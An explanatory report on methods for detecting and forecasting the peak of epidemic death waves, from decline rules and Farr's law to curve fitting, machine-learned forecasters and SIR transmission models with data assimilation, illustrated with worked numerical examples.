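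Smoothing has the same problem at the end of a series. A forecaster can smooth a week in the middle by averaging it with the weeks on both sides, but the newest week has no later week to include. Averaging only past weeks introduces a delay. In the made-up wave at the start of this report, deaths peak in week 7, but the average of each week and the two before it peaks in week 8 and first falls in week 9. *Comparison of sequential monitoring methods for environmental time series* lists inaccuracy at the ends of a series and delayed detection as the main disadvantages of smoothing methods.

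Some forecasters report the reproduction number instead of the growth rate. If each infected person infects others exactly five days later, infections that fall by 10% a week imply a reproduction number of 0.9^(5/7), or about 0.93. Because deaths lag infections, an estimate based on deaths may stay below 1 after infections have begun to rise again.

The next table shows how many falls each rule needs if deaths rise by 25% in the final week before the peak and then fall by 10% a week, and if the counts exactly match the expected values.

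| Rule | Peak of 100 deaths | Peak of 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls | 2 | 2 |
| Three consecutive falls | 3 | 3 |
| Likelihood ratio above 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio above 100 | 5 | 2 |
| 95% probability of decline from a four-week trend | 3 | 3 |

The rules differ in how often they cause false alarms, so their figures cannot be compared directly. Andersson, Bock and Frisén (*Statistical surveillance of cyclical processes with application to turns in business cycles*, 2002) made methods comparable by setting the thresholds so that each method had the same median time to its first false alarm. They then compared the delays, the chance of detecting a turn within a given time and the predictive value of the alarms.

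Confirming a peak also takes longer than the required number of weekly falls in deaths, because the forecaster has to wait for data. If the forecaster uses each week's count only two weeks after the week ends, a rule that requires three falls can confirm a peak only about five weeks after the peak week.

### Dips and second peaks

All of these methods can go wrong if deaths fall and then rise again. Suppose the counts are 60, 80, 100, 85 and 80, with a standard deviation of 10. The likelihood ratio reaches about 3, below the threshold of 10. If the next count is 115, the ratio returns to 1, because the best-fitting curve is again one that is still rising.

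In a series ten times larger with only Poisson variation, the same dip would produce a likelihood ratio of about 50,000. Chance would not be a plausible explanation, but the dip could still come from something other than the epidemic, such as late registration over a holiday.

Other surveillance data have similar problems. Andersson, Kühlmann-Berenzon and colleagues found that the number of patients seen by Sweden's reporting doctors dropped every Christmas. They also suggested that some doctors lose interest in sending reports after the peak, which would make the decline look steeper than it was. If deaths and doctors' reports both fall at Christmas, a forecaster should therefore not treat them as two independent signs of a peak.

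A forecaster who can't wait for the late records after a holiday can leave the holiday weeks out of the trend or use a method that gives less weight to outliers. The Paris study describes a version of its growth estimate that does this. Such a method can reduce the effect of one odd week, but not of several weeks of slow reporting.

A second peak can also be real. Here, influenza B starts to spread as influenza A declines:

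| Week | Influenza A deaths | Influenza B deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 20 | 320 |
| 2 | 250 | 40 | 290 |
| 3 | 190 | 80 | 270 |
| 4 | 140 | 150 | 290 |
| 5 | 100 | 240 | 340 |
| 6 | 70 | 210 | 280 |

After two falls, a forecaster would declare in week 3 that deaths had peaked. That would be correct for influenza A but wrong for the total, which peaks in week 5. If influenza B had peaked at 200 deaths instead of 240, the total would have risen again to only 300, and the declaration would have been correct.

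Tracking the two types separately would have given an earlier warning, since influenza B deaths were already doubling each week. The Swedish laboratories reported the type of each case, but the researchers combined them in their analysis. Deaths are harder to separate because the standard cause-of-death codes do not distinguish seasonal influenza A from influenza B. Forecasters would have to divide them using laboratory results and allow for differences in the ages of those infected. In January 2026, the share of deaths in the United States fell even as influenza B rose.

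Researchers can sort out double peaks more easily once a wave is over. *Association between COVID-19 cases and international equity indices* (2020) describes rules for doing this with daily case counts. The researchers first smooth the series. If they find two peaks with no trough between them, they keep only the higher one. They then discard any peak that is too small compared with the highest in the series, using a cutoff they choose in advance. During a wave, a forecaster can compare a peak only with the highest so far. In the influenza example, the peak of 320 would be the highest until week 5, when it would become the smaller of two.

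## Predicting the peak from the shape of the curve and from past seasons

While deaths are still rising, there is no fall to detect, so a forecaster has to predict the peak. Several methods do this without modelling infection, either by extending the curve of deaths recorded so far or by assuming that the current wave will behave like earlier ones.

### Farr's law

William Farr, an early statistician who analysed England's death records, looked for a regular pattern in smallpox deaths. In a letter of 1840, published with the *Second Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, Deaths, and Marriages*, he smoothed the death counts by averaging neighbouring periods. He then calculated a series of rates of change, multiplying each rate by the same constant to get the next. He warned that the rates would vary with population density and the number of people still susceptible, and he wanted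 to examine several epidemics before settling on average values.

In its modern form, Farr's law concerns the growth ratio, which is one week's deaths divided by the previous week's. The law holds that each growth ratio equals the one before it multiplied by a constant *c*. If *c* is below 1, growth slows, stops and turns into decline. The logarithm of deaths then follows a parabola, which makes the curve of deaths a symmetric bell. Three counts are enough to calculate *c* and the latest growth ratio *r*, and these give the time left until the peak:

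weeks until the peak = ln(*r*) ÷ (−ln *c*) − ½

The made-up wave at the start of this report began with 100, 180 and 290 deaths. The growth ratios are 1.80 and 1.61, so *c* is 1.61/1.80, or 0.895. The next ratio should be 1.61 × 0.895 = 1.44, which gives 418 deaths in week 4. Repeating this step predicts a peak of 645 deaths in week 7. The wave did peak in week 7, but at 590 deaths.

That success depends on an exact count in week 3. A change of only 10 has a large effect on the forecast, and chance alone would typically move a count of 290 by about 17.

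| Deaths in week 3 | Constant *c* | Predicted peak week | Predicted deaths at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 0.864 | 6 | 439 |
| 290 | 0.895 | 7 | 645 |
| 300 | 0.926 | 9 | 1,277 |

Fitting the parabola to more weeks reduces this problem but does not remove it early in a wave. Delays in recording deaths can also cause the method to predict a peak that is not coming.

The method can be tested on deaths from a smallpox epidemic in Norwich, England, in 1819. Olson and Reluga (2024), in *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*, reprint monthly counts that a local surgeon collected. The counts from March to September were 2, 15, 73, 156, 142, 84 and 42. At the end of June, monthly deaths had just doubled, but the counts for April to June give a *c* of 0.44 and a forecast of 146 deaths in July, close to the actual 142. The method then predicts 60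 deaths in August and 11 in September, far fewer than the 84 and 42 who died. It would have been useless a month earlier, because the counts for March to May predict a peak of 628 deaths in August, two months too late and four times too high.

Farr's best-known forecast was about cattle plague, in an 1866 letter that Olson and Reluga describe as probably the first mathematical forecast of an epidemic. The Spectator reported on 13 January 1866 that 9,120 animals had fallen ill in a week, up from 7,693. Six weeks later, it called the returns "again bad", with 18,001 animals ill, 1,400 more than the week before. But weekly growth had slowed from 19% to 8%. If growth had kept slowing at that pace, the plague would have peaked about five weeks later.

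In the annual report for 1865, which is in Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*, Hackney's medical officer of health wrote that deaths from the cattle plague had "almost precisely corresponded" with the curve that Farr had calculated from the early weeks. The officer expected few deaths after June. The plague did subside in 1866, but this is weak evidence for Farr's law, because Parliament passed a bill to control the disease that February, and effective controls would also have reduced deaths.

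The method failed badly for AIDS. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* describes a projection from annual US diagnoses for 1981 to 1987, with *c* fixed at 0.8647. This value implies a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.6 years, so about 95% of all cases would occur within roughly ten years. Diagnoses kept rising into the early 1990s, and the epidemic never ended. The early slowdown in growth did not mean that growth would keep slowing at the same rate until cases disappeared.

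### The bell curve of spring 2020

Researchers returned to Farr's law during the COVID-19 pandemic. *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* argued that simple models could be useful for a new disease with little data. *COVID-19*, an article from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford, predicted a roughly symmetric decline after infections peaked.

The most influential use of the idea was a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which projected deaths in US states and other countries. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, the choice of a symmetric bell went back to Farr, and the outbreak in Wuhan in February 2020 had roughly that shape. A bell-shaped curve of deaths has the formula:

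deaths on day *t* = *H* × exp[−(*t* − *m*)² ÷ (2σ²)]

Here *H* is the height of the peak, *m* is its date and σ is the width of the curve. A forecaster can estimate all three from the rising side, and they also determine the falling side. If deaths on this curve take three weeks to rise from a tenth of the peak to the peak, they take another three weeks to fall back to a tenth.

There is little reason to expect a wave to fall at the same rate as it rose. The rise depends on how fast the virus spread before people changed their behaviour, and the fall depends on how fast it spread afterwards. Suppose each infected person infects others five days later, and the reproduction number drops from 2 to 0.8. Infections would grow by 164% a week before the drop and shrink by only 27% a week after it.

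The next table shows how much this can matter for two curves that both rise with a σ of 10 days. One falls with the same σ, and the other falls with a σ of 20 days.

| Days after the peak | Deaths if the fall is symmetric | Deaths if the fall is slower |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 78% of peak | 94% of peak |
| 14 | 38% | 78% |
| 21 | 11% | 58% |
| 28 | 2% | 38% |

A forecaster who predicted the date and height of this peak perfectly would still miss a third of all deaths in the wave. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* reports the same kind of error in IHME's early model, which underestimated total deaths because deaths in several places declined more slowly than it projected. In Spain, the peak was flat instead of pointed.

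Prediction intervals that cover only the uncertainty in *H*, *m* and σ do not account for error in the assumed shape of the curve. As more data arrive, the estimates become more precise and the intervals narrow, even if no symmetric curve can fit the decline. A bell curve also has only one peak, so the model could not predict a second wave. And because every bell curve eventually falls, a predicted peak was partly an assumption, especially in places where growth had barely slowed.

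IHME updated the model several times, and in May 2020 it combined curve fitting with a model of transmission. This let the forecasts respond to changes in behaviour, which a fixed curve cannot do. *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* raises the more general objection that nobody knows in advance which feature of an epidemic a curve without an epidemiological basis can predict.

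### Damped trends and autoregression

Forecasters can also make a weaker assumption, that recent growth will continue for a while but fade. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020), in *COVID-19 short-term forecasts*, began with forecasts of this general kind, extending recent trends in cases and deaths by about a week. They fitted straight lines to many short stretches of the data, averaged the lines into a trend and projected it cautiously, because simply extending a flexible trend makes forecasts swing wildly. By 24 March 2020, some of their forecasts were already too high, as they had expected would happen once growth began to slow.

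A damped trend builds the slowdown into the forecast. It multiplies the growth rate by a factor φ, between 0 and 1, for each week ahead:

growth in week *h* of the forecast = φ^*h* × latest growth

Growth here means the change in the logarithm of deaths. With φ at 0.7, growth of about 24% a week becomes 17% in the first week of the forecast, 11% in the second and 8% in the third. Growth approaches zero but never becomes negative, so a forecast with a damped trend levels off. Damping can reduce forecast error near a peak, but it cannot predict the decline.

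Autoregression predicts the next count from the last few counts, using weights estimated from past data. A version with two weeks of data might be:

deaths next week = 1.7 × deaths this week − 0.75 × deaths last week

The negative weight allows this forecast to turn from rising to falling. The table shows four methods applied to the made-up wave in week 5, when the latest three counts were 290, 410 and 510. The values of φ and the autoregressive weights are only illustrative.

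| Method | Week 6 | Week 7 | Week 8 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 634 | 789 | 982 | 1,221 |
| Damped trend | 594 | 661 | 713 | 751 |
| Autoregression | 560 | 569 | 547 | 504 |
| Farr's law | 558 | 537 | 455 | 339 |
| Actual deaths | 570 | 590 | 560 | 480 |

All four forecasts are within about 11% of the actual value one week ahead, but by week 9 the highest is more than three times the lowest. Every method uses the same data up to week 5, so the difference comes entirely from their assumptions about growth.

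Autoregression does best here because the weights suit this wave. These weights make every forecast rise eventually turn into a fall, regardless of how the virus is spreading. In a wave that grew for longer than those in the training data, the forecast would peak too soon. Schienle found that many models forecasting respiratory disease in Germany in 2024–25 predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For hospitalisations, some forecasts turned down in late January, although the peak came in mid-February. Too much damping is one possible cause of this pattern.

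### Matching the current wave to past ones

Instead of choosing a formula, a forecaster can look for past waves that resembled the current one and see what happened next. Suppose deaths have grown by 30% and then 20%, reaching 468 a week. In three past seasons with similar growth, deaths changed as follows over the next two weeks:

| Past season | Change in first week | Change in second week | Forecast for current wave in two weeks |
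|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8% | −6% | 475 |
| B | −4% | −15% | 382 |
| C | +16% | +9% | 592 |

The forecasts average 483 deaths, but their spread is more informative. If this wave follows season B, deaths will peak this week. If it follows A, they will peak next week, and if it follows C, they will still be rising in two weeks. Unlike a bell curve, this method can predict a slow decline or a second peak if a similar past wave had one.

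In spring 2020, China's was the only completed COVID-19 wave that forecasters could use as a model. Castle and colleagues smoothed China's curve and matched it to each country's curve at different time lags. By 16 April, they preferred these forecasts for most countries. They thought the method probably worked best from the peak onwards, or during the slowdown just before it. They waited for at least four later observations before dating a peak in deaths, and warned that it might be only a local peak.

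The choice of method made a large difference for a country still far from its peak. Brazil had 97,100 confirmed cases on 2 May 2020. Castle and colleagues' trend forecast implied about 71,000 more cases over the next week, while matching Brazil to China implied only 25,000. Their table listed no peak yet for Brazil. China's wave had ended quickly under strict controls, so matching Brazil to it meant assuming that Brazil's growth was about to slow in the same way.

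Forecasters can supplement the few past waves with simulated ones. The synthetic method of analogues (sMOA) searches a library of simulated outbreaks for ones that resemble the latest data. In *The proportion of all models…*, Murph, Gibson and colleagues compared it with other models of COVID-19 cases, starting in August 2020. It beat most of them over periods ending on any date between October 2020 and March 2023. It did worse at the beginning because it failed to predict a dip in cases shortly before October 2020. A model can therefore miss a turn in cases and still perform well on average over two and a half years.

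### A rule for Swedish influenza seasons

Andersson and colleagues used eight seasons of Swedish laboratory diagnoses, from 1998–99 to 2005–06, to derive a formula that a public health agency could use with a calculator. Early seasons in these data tended to have higher peaks. The formula uses two numbers, *S* and *D*. *S* is the week in which diagnoses first exceed 10, counting calendar week 40 as week 0. *D* is the number of weeks diagnoses then take to exceed 30.

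peak week = 5.62 + 0.96*S* + 1.36*D*

diagnoses at peak = 482 − 18.6*S* − 27.6*D*

In 2005–06, diagnoses passed 10 in week 12 and 30 in week 17. Putting these rounded numbers into the formulas gives a peak of 121 diagnoses in week 24. The actual peak came in week 24, with about 119 diagnoses. In the eight seasons, diagnoses passed the second threshold three to eight weeks before the peak, which would give a hospital useful warning.

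The median error was 0.9 weeks for the peak's timing and 28% for its height. However, Andersson and colleagues had used the same eight seasons to choose the numbers in the formulas. When they left out each season in turn and predicted it from the other seven, the median errors rose to 1.35 weeks and 37%. In three of the eight seasons, the predicted date was wrong by about three weeks.

As a baseline, predicting each season's peak as the average of the other seven gives median errors of about four weeks for timing and 46% for height. Compared with this, using early diagnoses helped a lot with the date of the peak but much less with its height. Andersson and colleagues also gave an even simpler rule, that the peak comes about eight weeks after diagnoses first exceed 10. Its median error was two weeks, and its largest was four.

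The rule predicts diagnoses, not deaths, so a forecaster would still have to allow for the delay and the changing ratio between the two. The thresholds also depend on how much Swedish laboratories tested at the time. If doctors test twice as many patients, diagnoses will pass 10 earlier even in an identical epidemic, and the rule will predict an earlier and higher peak. A similar rule for deaths would need new thresholds, tested on more than eight seasons.

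### Machine-learned forecasters

Machine learning also relies on past waves, but which features matter is determined from the data. Each past week is a training example. The inputs might be recent counts, the time of year and the size of the state, and the correct answer is the count one to four weeks later. The program adjusts its calculations to reduce its errors across thousands of examples. Some programs also use information from other places, like the neural network in *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025).

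Weekly death counts from 50 states over 30 weeks provide 1,500 examples for training a forecasting program, but if every state had one wave at about the same time, they amount to little more than one independent example of a peak. Simulated seasons can add more peaks, but only of the kinds the simulation can produce.

Google researchers went a step further and had an AI system write the forecasting programs. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe how it works:

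1. A language model writes a program that forecasts COVID-19 hospital admissions.
2. The system runs the program on past data and scores its forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS).
3. It picks one of the programs written so far, favouring those that score well or that it has explored little, and asks the language model to improve it.
4. It repeats this hundreds of times and keeps the best program.

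For each part of the 2024–25 season, the system chose a program using the previous six weeks, then forecast the weeks that followed. Its average WIS across 52 states and territories was 26, compared with 29 for the official US ensemble, an improvement of about 10%. The test was retrospective and used data available on 1 May 2025, whereas the official teams had to forecast as the season unfolded. Any corrections in the later data may explain part of the gain, since final data made forecasts look better in the tests by McDonald and colleagues.

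Aygün and colleagues also asked the AI system to reproduce other teams' methods, combine them and try new ideas. Fourteen of the resulting programs beat the official ensemble, and ten of those combined two existing methods. The methods that appeared most often in successful combinations were two old ones, a seasonal average of past years and an autoregression on recent weeks. This second test covered only three weekly forecast dates, too few to show how the programs handle both the rise and the fall of a wave.

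Google's model faced a stronger test the next winter, when the company entered CDC's FluSight project. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists the model among those submitting live forecasts, which could not benefit from later corrections. Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that it ranked first in CDC's evaluation of 39 models for the 2025–26 season. The project's own ensemble ranked seventh in that evaluation.

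Machine learning had no such lead in earlier seasons. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons up to 2024–25 and found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than machine learning when the target was doctor's visits for influenza-like illness, but neither has been consistently better since the target changed to hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, which suggests that experience with the data may matter as much as the type of model.

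A model can rank first for a whole season without predicting the peak well. The 2025–26 season had about 26 weekly forecast dates. If all weeks counted equally, a model that was 10% better than its rival in 22 weeks and 20% worse in the four weeks around the peak would still finish about 5% ahead. To find out which model was best around the peak, CDC would have to score those weeks separately.

These tests of machine-learned forecasters also covered cases, doctor's visits or hospital admissions, not deaths. A program that forecasts deaths would have fewer events to learn from. Its developers would have to train it on the incomplete counts available each week, or it would treat a drop caused by late records as a real decline.

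## Predicting the peak by modelling transmission, and how far ahead this can work

A transmission model predicts the peak from how a virus spreads. Growth slows as fewer people are left to infect, so a forecaster who knows how contagious the virus is and how many people can still catch it can calculate when infections will peak. Both numbers are uncertain early in a wave, and small errors in them can move the predicted peak by weeks.

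### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

Kermack and McKendrick published the basic model in 1927. It divides a population into people who can still catch the virus (*S*), people who are infected and contagious (*I*), and people who have recovered or died (*R*). Each letter stands for a share of the population, and the three shares add up to 1. Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Incidence and Prevalence Peak Data for SIR Forecasting Applications*, write the model as three equations:

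d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − γ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a share changes. New infections, β*SI*, depend on how many people are contagious and how many susceptible people they meet. The transmission rate β is higher for a more contagious virus. The recovery rate γ is one divided by the average infectious period, so 0.2 a day if that period is five days.

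The basic reproduction number, *R*₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. In this model it equals β/γ. Once only a share *S* of the population is susceptible, the reproduction number is *R*₀ × *S*.

The second equation gives the peak in the number of people currently infected. It can be rewritten as d*I*/d*t* = *I* × (β*S* − γ), which is zero when:

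*S* = γ/β = 1/*R*₀

With an *R*₀ of 1.5, the number infected peaks when two-thirds of people are still susceptible. The peak in new infections comes from the rate of change of β*SI*:

d(β*SI*)/d*t* = β*SI* × (β*S* − γ − β*I*)

This is zero when:

*S* = 1/*R*₀ + *I*

Because *S* only falls, it reaches this higher level first, and new infections peak before the number infected does. With an *R*₀ of 1.5, new infections peak when 72.7% of people are susceptible and 6.0% are infected. If people are contagious for five days on average, the number infected peaks nearly five days later, at 6.3%. New infections start to fall while the reproduction number is still about 1.09, because the loss of susceptible people outweighs the small rise in the number infected.

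Deaths follow new infections, not the number infected, with a delay of a little over three weeks for COVID-19 and about a week and a half for influenza in 1918.

*R*₀ also determines the height of the peak. If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, the largest share infected at once is, according to *Dynamics of multi-stage infections on networks* (2015):

peak share infected = 1 − (1 + ln *R*₀) ÷ *R*₀

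This gives 6.3% for an *R*₀ of 1.5 and 15.3% for an *R*₀ of 2. The wave continues long after the peak. With an *R*₀ of 1.5, about 58% of people eventually catch the virus, more than half of them after new infections have peaked.

The 1/*R*₀ rule unrealistically assumes that an infected person is equally likely to recover on any day, however long ago the infection began. Tverskoi, Gothard and Rempala note in *Approximating Peak Prevalence in Multistage SIR Epidemics* (2026) that the rule generally fails with more realistic infectious periods. If everyone were contagious for exactly five days, for example, the number infected would peak when today's new infections equalled those of five days ago.

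### What else ends a wave

Many waves peak before immunity alone would stop them. *COVID-19 epidemic peaks distribution in the United-States of America* lists behaviour, season, weather and new variants among the explanations for COVID-19 peaks that differed from forecasts. These made-up examples show how such changes can move the reproduction number above or below 1.

| Change | Reproduction number before | After |
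|---|---|---|
| People reduce their contacts by 30% | 1.30 | 0.91 |
| Schools, the site of 20% of transmission, close for a holiday | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Winter air becomes more humid | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| A new variant raises the susceptible share from 40% to 60% | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The first three changes can end a wave, but only while they last. When schools reopen, the reproduction number returns to almost 1.15, and infections grow again. A forecaster who mistook the holiday dip for the effect of immunity would predict a lasting decline.

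Behaviour is particularly hard to predict because it can depend on the epidemic itself. People may stay at home when deaths rise and go out again when deaths fall. Since deaths lag infections by weeks, both reactions come late, which can produce a second wave.

The weather example uses a formula for influenza from Pei, Cane and Shaman (2019), in *Predictability in process-based ensemble forecast of influenza*:

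*R*₀ = exp(−180*q* + *b*) + *R*₀min

Here *q* is the kilograms of water vapour in each kilogram of air, *R*₀min is the lowest possible value of *R*₀, and *b* sets how far *R*₀ can rise above it. With *R*₀min at 1.2 and *b* at zero, raising the humidity from 4 to 8 grams per kilogram lowers *R*₀ from 1.69 to 1.44. If 65% of people are susceptible, this drop is enough to end the wave.

A wave can also end sooner than the basic model predicts if immunity builds up fastest among people with many contacts. Suppose half the population has three times as many contacts as the other half, people mix in proportion to their contacts, and *R*₀ is 1.4. The reproduction number falls to 1 once about 31% of the half with more contacts and 11% of the other half have caught the virus. That is 21% of the whole population, compared with 29% if everyone had the same number of contacts. But if the two halves rarely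 met, the virus could peak in one and then start to spread in the other.

In the table's last example, *R*₀ is 2 and infections are falling because only 40% of people are susceptible. A new variant that can infect enough of the immune people would make infections rise again, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

### How a small early difference grows

Even if none of these things happens, the forecaster has to estimate *R*₀ from a few early counts. Suppose a new virus reaches a country of 50 million people, all of them susceptible. People are contagious for half a week on average, one infection in a thousand is fatal, and every death comes the same number of days after infection. The first four weekly counts are 5, 10, 16 and 31 deaths. The table shows the model's results for two values of *R*₀, with the starting level adjusted to fit the counts.

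| | Recorded | *R*₀ = 1.25 | *R*₀ = 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in week 1 | 5 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Deaths in week 2 | 10 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Deaths in week 3 | 16 | 17.1 | 16.5 |
| Deaths in week 4 | 31 | 28.2 | 33.2 |
| Peak week | | 16 | 13 |
| Deaths in peak week | | about 2,150 | about 3,750 |

The two versions fit about equally well. If the counts vary only by Poisson noise, the recorded counts are just 5% more probable under the lower value. But the peaks are three weeks apart, and one is about 75% higher than the other.

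A complete count for week 5 would probably show which value is closer, since the lower one implies about 47 deaths that week and the higher one about 67. But the first count will be far from complete.

Even with perfect counts, some uncertainty remains because different combinations of *R*₀ and infectious period can produce the same early growth, which depends on (*R*₀ − 1) divided by the infectious period. An *R*₀ of 1.3 with a three-day infectious period and an *R*₀ of 1.5 with a five-day period both imply growth of about 10% a day, but daily infections peak about a third higher in the second case. Telling the two apart early in a wave requires separate evidence, such as studies of how long patients remain contagious.

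Real forecasts have shown the same sensitivity. *Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model* tested a transmission model on the 2009 influenza pandemic. Using data up to week 15, the model predicted a peak of 230 to 283 million cases a week because it greatly overestimated the number of susceptible people. Three weeks later, shortly before the peak, it predicted 1.2 to 1.9 million cases a week, and its weekly forecasts were too low.

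An assumption that cannot be tested against the data can matter just as much. *Prediction of the Epidemic Peak of Coronavirus Disease in Japan, 2020* predicted a peak on 10 August, with a 95% interval from 24 July to 31 August. This interval covered uncertainty in the fitted values but not in the assumed rate at which infections were identified. Lowering that rate from 0.1 to 0.01 moved the predicted peak to 12 July, outside the interval, without changing *R*₀.

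### Refitting the model every week

Weather forecasters face a similar problem, since small errors in their estimate of today's weather grow into large errors in next week's forecast. They correct their models with each new set of observations, which is called data assimilation. Jeffrey Shaman, Alicia Karspeck and other researchers adapted this method to influenza. *Forecasting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Shaman, 2016) describes the system, which combines a transmission model driven by humidity with weekly estimates of influenza activity.

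The model is a version of the one above in which people gradually lose their immunity. The researchers had checked it against weekly excess deaths from pneumonia and influenza, converting simulated cases into later deaths. For the forecasts, they used estimates of doctor visits based on Google searches, multiplied by the share of patients who tested positive for influenza.

*Influenza forecast optimization when using different surveillance data types and geographic scale* sets out the weekly cycle of a later version:

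1. In early October, the system starts 300 simulations, each with randomly chosen values for the susceptible share, the infected share, the infectious period and other unknowns.
2. It runs them all forward to the next weekly observation.
3. It compares the simulated activity with the observation and adjusts every simulation, including the values that nobody can observe.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 each week up to the forecast date, then runs the adjusted simulations to the end of the season without further correction.

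The system uses a method called the ensemble adjustment Kalman filter for the third step. Suppose the simulations average 200 new infections for the week, with a standard deviation of 40, and surveillance gives 260, with a standard error of 30. The filter weights the observation by:

40² ÷ (40² + 30²) = 64%

The filter raises the average number of infections from 200 to about 238. It then adjusts the other simulated values according to how they vary with infections across the simulations. If simulations with ten more infections tend to have an *R*₀ that is 0.02 higher, the filter raises the average *R*₀ from 1.40 to about 1.48. This changes the whole forecast, including the peak.

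A forecast is more likely to be right if most of the simulations peak in the same week than if their peaks are spread over two months. Shaman and colleagues compared the spread of past forecasts with their accuracy and used the results to estimate how likely each new forecast was to be right. They ran the system in real time for 108 US cities in the 2012–13 season. By the last week of 2012, before most of the cities had peaked, 63% of the forecasts were within a week of the actual peak.

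A forecast that keeps changing is another warning sign. *Improved Discrimination of Influenza Forecast Accuracy Using Consecutive Predictions* compares forecasts for two cities in late 2014. The predicted timing and height of the peak changed considerably from week to week for Cary, North Carolina, while successive forecasts for Indianapolis were similar. The study used the consistency between successive forecasts, together with the spread of the simulations, to judge which forecasts to trust.

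Refitting corrects the model after transmission changes, but it does not predict the change. If schools close next week, the system will lower its estimate of transmission only once the effect appears in the data, which would take weeks if deaths were the only data.

### The case against precise forecasts

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that nobody can precisely forecast the turning point of an epidemic that is still growing, even with perfect data.

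Their model adds a group of susceptible people in confinement, as in a lockdown. People enter confinement at a rate *q* and leave it at a rate *p*, either because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. The researchers assumed that too few people had caught the virus for immunity to matter. In the long run, a share *p*/(*p* + *q*) of susceptible people remains outside confinement, and the reproduction number settles at:

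*R*₀ × *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*)

If the reproduction number drops below 1, infections peak and fall. If it stays above 1, growth slows and then continues at a lower rate until immunity ends it. Growth slows in both cases, so the slowdown alone does not show which is happening.

The next table applies their equations to the values they used in a simulated epidemic (β = 0.425, *q* = 0.062 and a combined recovery and death rate of 0.021, all per day). Only *p* differs between the rows. Day 0 is the start of confinement.

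| Confined people who leave each day | Daily growth on day 18 | Growth from day 18 to day 60 | Peak due to confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 14% | 11-fold | None |
| 0.3% | 13% | 6-fold | Day 87 |
| 0.1% | 13% | 4-fold | Day 54 |

On day 18, the numbers infected in the three epidemics are within 10% of one another and growing at almost the same rate. A forecaster with real data could not tell them apart, although one will peak five weeks before another and the third will not peak until immunity stops it.

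Spain was in this position on 29 March 2020, 18 days after it closed schools and universities. Castro and colleagues fitted the model to official counts of active cases, daily recoveries and daily deaths. The model fitted past data well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Infections peaked in only 26% of the combinations of values consistent with the data.

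Active cases did peak, around 18 April. This does not make the 26% wrong, because the forecast assumed that existing measures would continue. Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and nobody knows what would have happened without the closure. Castro and colleagues thought the stricter measures might have helped bring about the peak.

After the peak, the fits' ranges looked narrower, but the actual numbers still departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. The predicted date on which active cases would drop below 1,000 ranged over about three months.

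To see whether better data would solve the problem, the researchers fitted the model to simulated data with no gaps or noise. The possible trajectories still spread out quickly, and adding more days of data did not always narrow them. This is good evidence that the size of the epidemic was hard to predict. It is weaker evidence that the direction was hard to predict, because confinement could not stop the simulated epidemic, and the fit gave that outcome a probability of 97%.

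The values fitted to Spain also imply an *R*₀ of about 20, far too high for the virus of early 2020. One likely reason is that official counts included people as active cases long after they had stopped being contagious. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that values fitted to such simple models do not directly measure transmission. The exact probabilities are therefore less reliable than the general argument, which assumes only that a threshold separates slower growth from decline and that the data cannot show which side of it an epidemic is on.

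They concluded that forecasters should give probabilities for different outcomes, not a single date, and that governments should not treat slowing growth as a reason to delay strong measures.

### When forecasts can do better

Spain in March 2020 was an unusually hard case, with a new virus, new restrictions and no earlier waves for comparison. Seasonal influenza returns every winter, so a forecaster can rule out peaks unlike any seen before. Murph and colleagues explain that without such limits, slight changes in early data can make a transmission model predict wildly unrealistic peaks. They worked out how to convert the date and height of past peaks in new hospital admissions into values of β and γ, which constrain the fit.

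Their simulations used a range of peak times from an earlier influenza model, centred on week 18 with a standard deviation of four weeks. If the early data alone put this season's peak in week 26, with a standard error of eight weeks, combining the two estimates would move the forecast to about week 20, with a standard error of 3.6 weeks. Each estimate is weighted by the inverse of its variance, so the one from the earlier model gets 80% of the weight. In an unusually late season, this would make the forecast worse by pulling it too early.

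Past seasons are a better guide to the date of the peak than to its height. The Swedish peaks described earlier all fell within the same three months or so of the year, but the highest was nearly seven times the lowest. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (2026) also found the date easier to predict than the height, at children's hospitals in Santiago, Chile. Its model, which combined transmission with data from past seasons, gave useful predictions of the peak date at least two weeks ahead in every hospital. Predictions of the height became reliable only later, after growth had begun to slow.

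An uncertain forecast can still help someone make a decision. Suppose preparing extra beds costs a hospital €100,000 and saves it €300,000 if admissions keep rising. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of a further rise is above one in three. Castro and colleagues recommend probabilistic forecasts, and on 29 March their model put the probability that existing measures would fail to stop growth at 74%, which would have been high enough to justify preparing the beds. But it is hard to know whether such probabilities are right. Shaman and colleagues could check theirs against data from many cities and seasons, but there is no such record for a new pandemic.

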